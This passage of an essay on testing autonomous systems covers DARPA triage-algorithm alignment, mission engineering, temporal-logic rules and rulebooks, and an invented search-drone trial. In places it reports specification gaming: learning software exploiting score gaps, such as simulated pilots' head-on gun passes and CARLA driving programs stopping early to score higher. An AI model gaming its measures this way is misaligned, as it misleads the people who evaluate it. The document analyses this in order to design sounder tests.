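An algorithm can share a medic's priorities and still misread wounds. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that anyone deciding whether to delegate should weigh an AI's values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. Suppose one algorithm shares all the medic's priorities but misjudges injuries in 20% of cases. Another misjudges only 2%, but its different priorities change its choice in 5% of cases. The medic should usually prefer the second, even though the first has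 a higher alignment score. Sparrow and colleagues want users' trust to match a system's reliability, but a closer match in values could raise trust without improving reliability.

The program's researchers reasonably reply that competence comes first. McVay and colleagues describe their goal as AI "beyond competence", and *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) presents the alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust. Testers can check competence on the many cases where experts agree and use the alignment score only for the rest. Trust also matters because an accurate system saves nobody if medics refuse to use it. Smith and colleagues add that some decisions must be made within seconds, too fast for a person to review each one.

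Bias is a harder problem. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm matched to someone who puts great weight on quality of life might give lower priority to people with severe disabilities. Two of the attributes in McVay's study, blame and ties to one's own unit, are even more troubling because the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine which wounded soldiers are treated first. If the thief in the triage example were an enemy soldier, the algorithm with the high weight on merit would break that rule. Experts may disagree about such a case, but that doesn't make both answers acceptable.

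Defenders of personal profiles can answer that measuring a preference doesn't endorse it. Medics already have these preferences, but nobody records them. A profile makes them visible, so a commander can forbid the unacceptable ones. Cohn and colleagues want profiles to supplement medical doctrine without overriding it. That is the right limit, but it leaves profiles fewer decisions to influence. Researchers would need to test whether medics still prefer a matched algorithm once doctrine has ruled out the choices on which medics differ most.

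Someone also has to choose the profile. The program set up a separate strand of work on law, ethics and future Pentagon policy, according to I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*, but its published results concern trust and don't settle who should choose. If each medic uses a personal profile, a wounded soldier's chances depend on which medic's profile is used. Averaging the experts' choices doesn't work well either. If half of them always treat the chest wound and half never do, the averaged profile treats it at random half the time, which none of them would defend.

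A single approved profile would treat casualties consistently, but it would give up the personal match that, in the studies, raised trust. It would also repeat one person's or committee's errors across the whole force. Even so, it is probably the best of these options for decisions that no human reviews. The medical authorities who write triage doctrine could choose the profile and publish it, so soldiers would know the rule before any of them needed treatment.

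## Five ways to define a correctly executed mission

If medical authorities publish an approved triage profile, the correct decision is the one that the person behind the profile would have made. The other cases used four other definitions: following written rules, achieving a measured outcome, matching a reference performer, and satisfying expert judges.

The Navy helicopter met the written rules in its contract but still misidentified sandbags as obstacles. The Army judged the Sergeant York by an outcome, the losses of the force it protected. The Pentagon's AI test manual also includes questions about outcomes. The eye-screening software IDx-DR had to agree with expert graders, and British law compares driverless cars with a careful and competent driver.

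Experts judged whether the helicopter's landing sites were good, and DARPA matched triage algorithms to selected people. The Air Force has published no mission target for its uncrewed fighters, and the published figures on Maven in Iran are mostly counts of targets struck.

| Definition | What testers need | What it misses | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping written rules | Rules precise enough to check | Whatever the writers didn't foresee, and whether the job gets done | Do nothing, or use a gap in the wording |
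| Reaching a measured outcome | A known right answer, realistic conditions and enough trials | How the system got there, and any harm outside the measure | Test in easy conditions, or take risks that the score ignores |
| Matching a reference performer | A person or model doing the same task in the same conditions | Errors that no person makes, and whether the reference is good enough | Choose a weak reference, or a task that people do badly |
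| Satisfying expert judges | Qualified judges who watch whole runs and use a fixed scale | Sound methods that look strange, and everything on runs nobody watches | Copy the style that judges like |
| Matching a chosen decision-maker | A record of that person's choices and a reason for choosing them | Whether the choices are right, and whether the system perceives the situation correctly | Choose a convenient person, or score agreement on easy cases |

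This can happen even when developers don't cheat, because software that learns from a score can find the gaps by itself, as the simulated fighter pilots did with their head-on gun passes.

### From a mission to a pass mark

"Find lost hikers" is a mission, but nobody can test it until somebody breaks it down. The Pentagon's method for this is mission engineering, which the Department of Defense's *Mission Engineering Guide* (2023) describes. Analysts state the objective, list the tasks that lead to it, describe the conditions, and choose measures with target values. Applied to the search drone, with invented numbers, the steps look like this:

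| Step | Search drone |
|---|---|
| Mission | Find an injured hiker soon enough for a rescue team to save them |
| Tasks | Launch, search the area, mark a possible person, confirm the mark, send the position |
| Conditions | Wooded hills at dusk, moderate wind, a hiker in dull clothing who lies still |
| Measure | Share of hidden dummies that the team locates within an hour |
| Threshold | 80%, shown with 80% confidence |

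Analysts first write a mission thread, the guide's term for a list of tasks that doesn't say who does them. They then assign people and machines to the tasks. This order makes fair comparisons easier. For example, a rescue team can use the same list for its baseline, a search on foot, and for a search with the drone, then compare the results on the same measure.

Testers need more than a list of tasks for a machine that makes its own choices. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense asks requirement writers to set out which decisions the machine has to make, what information it needs to make them, and how to tell whether a decision was good. The search drone has to decide where to look next, whether to mark a shape, and when to return. A team that specified only flight time and recall would never test how the drone decides where to look or when to return.

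The mission guide adds a measure of success above the measures of effectiveness and performance that operational testers use. In its example, an air force helps stop an enemy ground offensive. The measure of success is how much of the battlefield friendly forces still hold. A measure of effectiveness is how many of the targeted enemy units reach friendly troops in formations of platoon size or larger. A measure of performance is the number of sorties flown, which could match the plan even if friendly forces lost the ground.

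According to the guide, a good measure should also be "solution agnostic", meaning it doesn't favour one way of doing the job. "Share of dummies found within an hour" meets that condition, but "share of the area flown in parallel lanes" doesn't, because it assumes parallel lanes are the best way to search.

The threshold is the hardest part to justify. One of the guide's examples is to defeat 70% of an enemy fleet in less than five days. Analyzing the weapons alone could not produce that 70%, because it has to come from somebody's view of what the mission is for. For the drone, the one-hour limit matters as much as the 80%. If most hikers would survive a two-hour wait, that limit would reject drones that could save them.

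Repeatable tests help with the lower levels. The US standards institute NIST supports test methods that represent the tasks a drone and its pilot must perform, using inexpensive props that any site can build, so results from different places can be compared directly. A rescue team would still need test searches in real woods.

### Rules that a computer can check

Some requirements are rules about what must always or eventually happen. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A rule for the drone might be:

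G(inside) ∧ F≤60(found)

This formula means that at every moment of the flight the drone is inside the boundary, and at some moment in the first 60 minutes it finds the dummy. G stands for "always", F for "eventually", and ∧ for "and". The first half is about safety and the second is about the mission.

Driving rules divide in much the same way. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalises 19 objectives for self-driving cars, including an "always" rule to stay on the drivable part of the road and an "eventually" rule to reach the destination. Other researchers have translated parts of the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention into temporal logic, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025).

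A widely used version, signal temporal logic, also gives a score for how well a system kept a rule. For the boundary, the score could be the drone's distance from the line, positive inside and negative outside. The score for an "always" rule is the score at the worst moment. A drone that flies 100 metres inside the line all day but strays five metres over it for two seconds scores −5, the same as one that hovers five metres outside for ten minutes.

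Engineers can instead count the time a drone spends outside its permitted area, but then a brief flight deep into an airport's airspace looks minor. Chang and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by comparing their rules with people's preferences between pairs of driving paths. One rule required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. Requiring only the car's centre to do so reversed the rules' ranking of 69 pairs and lowered agreement with people from 81% to 79%. Satellite positions can be off by several metres, so a drone team also has to decide whether a crossing occurs when the drone itself is over the line or when its estimated position is.

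Formal rules can also contradict each other. In the Defense Department's example, engineers write that a robot arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp a tool. If they resolve the contradiction by listing the objects to avoid, the rules allow the arm to hit anything not on the list.

### Which rule yields

Driving rules that are sensible separately can also contradict each other, as in the robot arm example. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) describes a car in a narrow, partly blocked lane with an ambulance behind it. The car must let the ambulance pass, stay off the double yellow line and keep its distance from other vehicles. If no manoeuvre satisfies all three rules, software that treats every rule as absolute finds no permitted action, so the car stops and blocks the ambulance.

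Their remedy is to divide the rules into those the car may never break, such as its physical limits, and those it may bend. The software then looks for the path that violates the bendable rules by the smallest total amount, and compares the alternatives by their consequences, including the chance and severity of a collision with each road user. But to add up the violations, somebody has to decide how many centimetres over the line are as bad as passing a cyclist a metre too close.

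Rulebooks avoid that exchange rate by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them at the self-driving car company nuTonomy (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019). Each rule measures how badly a path breaks it. Path A is at least as good as path B if, for every rule A breaks more badly than B does, B breaks a higher-ranked rule more badly than A does. A car that can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double line therefore crosses the line, because avoiding collisions ranks higher. The car always has a path to choose, because at least one available path is at least as good as every path the rulebook compares it with. Where the rulebook doesn't rank one path against another, it deliberately leaves the choice open.

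Suppose the drone's rulebook ranks staying clear of crewed aircraft first, staying inside the boundary second, finding the hiker third and flying the planned grid last. If a rescue helicopter approaches and the drone can stay clear only by crossing the boundary, it should cross. If its camera shows a warm shape 20 metres outside the boundary, it should stay inside and report the shape to the team. If the team swapped the second and third rules, the drone should cross the boundary to look.

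Under a strict ranking of rules, a tiny difference on the top rule can outweigh any difference on the rules below it. Suppose one route has a one in ten million chance of a collision and another has two in ten million, but the second finds the hiker an hour sooner. The strict ranking favors the slower route, and it would rank staying on the ground higher still. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a threshold and counts only the risk above it. With a threshold of one in a million, both routes count as equally safe, and the next rule that separates them determines the choice.

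Somebody still has to choose the order of the rules. Chang and colleagues compared their ranking with people's preferences in 92 driving scenes. It agreed with the majority on about 81% of the pairs, nearly as often as the median person, who agreed on about 84%. But the dataset didn't allow them to include progress towards the destination, which their default ranking puts at the bottom with comfort, so the result provides no evidence about how people would weigh the car's mission against the other rules.

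The best ranking also changed from scene to scene. When pedestrians walked up close to the car, the default ranking favored a sharp move away, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that progress might rank above some road rules for an ambulance on duty. Censi and colleagues think that nationwide regulation, based on public discussion, should ideally set the main priorities. That is better than letting each company set its own.

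### One drone, five verdicts

In this invented example, a rescue team tests a search drone that plans its own route. On each of 40 runs, testers hide a dummy in wooded hills and give the drone an hour to find it. The target is an 80% success rate, shown with 80% confidence. The drone finds the dummy in time on 34 runs. Human crews searching on foot in similar conditions succeed on 31 of 40.

On three runs, two of them successful, the drone overshoots a turn and crosses the boundary of its permitted airspace. On five other successful runs it stays inside the boundary but leaves the search grid, the parallel lanes the team had planned. A panel of experienced searchers dislikes all five. The team's search leader reads the clues for every run without seeing the drone's route. The leader would have left the grid on six runs, including four of the five on which the drone left it.

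| Definition | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule: never cross the boundary | Three crossings in 40 runs | Fails |
| Outcome: 80% success, with 80% confidence | 34 of 40, with a lower bound of 78% | Narrowly misses |
| Reference performer: do better than the crews | 34 successes against 31 | Ahead, on weak evidence |
| Expert judges: 80% of runs successful and well searched | 29 of 40, or 73% | Fails |
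| Chosen decision-maker: make the leader's choice about the grid on 90% of runs | 37 of 40, or 93% | Passes |

The drone failed the outcome test despite succeeding 85% of the time, because a drone with a true success rate of exactly 80% would find at least 34 dummies in about 29% of such tests, and the team had accepted only a 20% risk of being misled. At 80% confidence, the result shows only that the true rate is at least about 78%. The drone would have passed if it had found one more dummy. The team could reasonably run more trials, as long as it decides how many before it sees any more results.

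The drone's 34 successes in 40 runs, against the crews' 31 in 40, are only weak evidence that it does better. If the 65 successes had been split at random between the two sets of runs, the drone would have got 34 or more about 28% of the time. If the true success rates were 85% and 77.5%, the team would need about 330 runs of each for an 80% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence. Using the same 40 sites for both would help, but not enough. Even if the drone had succeeded everywhere the crews did and at three more sites, chance alone would give it all three about one time in eight.

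The data do support a weaker claim, that with 95% confidence the drone is no more than about seven percentage points worse than the crews. A team that wants the drone mainly so that fewer volunteers have to climb cliffs in the dark might accept a gap of that size.

The judges' objection needs investigation because it could be prejudice or the most important finding of the test. The Defense Department warns in its autonomy guidebook that people often build existing practice into requirements without noticing, and that a machine's best way of doing a task may differ from a person's. But leaving the grid leaves ground unsearched, and the outcome test did not penalize this because every run had a dummy to find.

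Fisher and colleagues say that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. A car that speeds because it has misread the limit is different from one that speeds to avoid a crash. The drone's logs might show that it left the grid because its camera had picked up a scrap of clothing, or because it had lost track of its position and then came across the dummy by chance. Testers should treat the first as good searching and the second as a fault, although the drone found the dummy both times.

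The match with the leader is the only clear pass but the least impressive result. On 33 runs, neither the drone nor the leader would have left the grid, so agreement was easy. They agreed on four of the seven runs where at least one of them would have left it.

The team has to choose its definition before the test. Otherwise the company can cite the leader's agreement, its critics can cite the boundary, and each will be right by its own definition. A bad drone with a 20% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass at least one 67% of the time.

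### Putting safety and the mission into one verdict

The drone did fairly well on the mission but broke a safety rule, so the team also has to decide how to combine the two results. Among the cases, civil aviation treats safety as a requirement that must be met, the Pentagon's AI test manual treats it as one input into a wider judgement, and US medical device law weighs risks against benefits.

If safety is a gate, the drone fails because of its three crossings. The team could instead apply a less strict rule to each run, counting any run with a crossing as unsuccessful. The drone would then have 32 successes out of 40, and the lower bound on its success rate would fall to about 73%. If safety is one input, testers look at where the crossings happened and how to prevent them. They might approve the drone on condition that the team plans its grid 50 metres inside the boundary, then repeat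 the test to check that the wider margin works.

If the team trades safety against the mission, it needs to decide how to weigh a boundary crossing against a found hiker. Taking the observed numbers at face value, the drone found three more dummies than the crews and crossed the boundary three more times. It does better than the crews only if a crossing does less harm than finding a hiker does good. A crossing over an empty field does almost no harm, but one beside an airport could bring down an aircraft and kill far more than one person. A single exchange rate for all boundaries would therefore be wrong for nearly all of them.

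A badly chosen formula can reward stopping early. In CARLA, a simulator researchers use to test driving software, the main score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty that compounds with each infraction, as *SimLingo* (2025) explains. Suppose every infraction multiplies the score by 0.7 and a car commits one in each fifth of its route. If it stops three-fifths of the way, it scores 60 × 0.7³, or about 21 out of 100. If it finishes, it scores 100 × 0.7⁵, or about 17.

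*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that driving programs often scored higher by stopping early, and that a later version of the benchmark changed the penalty to reward finishing the route. For long routes, *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses a normalised score that doesn't fall just because a car has driven further. It also reports the share of scenarios that a car completes correctly, which is easier to interpret.

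The best rule probably depends on who bears the risk. Passengers in a nearby aircraft gain nothing from the search and never agreed to the danger, so their safety should be a gate. The hiker gains from the search and would probably accept some risk of a drone falling nearby, so a trade is fairer there. The gate should have a threshold, like Wongpiromsarn's, so that a drone gets no credit for being ten times safer than necessary. The mission also needs a minimum, because otherwise a drone that never took off would pass.

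Run-time monitors make a gate easier to enforce. In its autonomy guidebook, the Defense Department says an authority can accept weaker evidence about complex software if a validated monitor intervenes at the limits. A monitor that ended each run at the boundary would have prevented all three violations. The drone would have lost at most two finds and still finished at least one ahead of the crews.

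Monitors can also be too cautious. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe how engineers turn "the robot must not collide with a human" into a check that the braking distance is shorter than the distance to any obstacle. That works for a robot in a factory. A car that stopped for every sensed object would be able to drive much less of the time, but telling a pedestrian from a moving vehicle requires the kind of learned perception whose errors the monitor is supposed to guard against.

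Sometimes stopping is the correct result. If a crewed helicopter enters the search area, the drone should leave, even if the hiker is still missing. Stopping is right when going on would probably do more harm than the mission is worth, when stopping is safe, and when somebody else can take over the job or the job can wait. Waymo's cars failed the second condition in the San Francisco power cut, because they blocked other traffic when they stopped in junctions. Garmin's Autoland can't meet the third, because the plane will crash if the system doesn't land it.

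Tests have to include cases in which the drone should abandon its search, or developers will learn that abandoning a mission never improves their results. The team could add ten runs in which a helicopter arrives, and report separately how often the drone left when it should have and how often it gave up when it could safely have gone on. A single success rate would not distinguish a drone that gives up too often from one that stays when it should leave. A drone that abandons all ten of those runs and 12 of the ordinary 40 is safe but wastes nearly a third of its ordinary searches, while one that abandons none endangers the helicopter crew.

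A correct refusal also has to include a report. When the drone turns back, it should send the team a map of the ground it hasn't searched, so that somebody can search it on foot.
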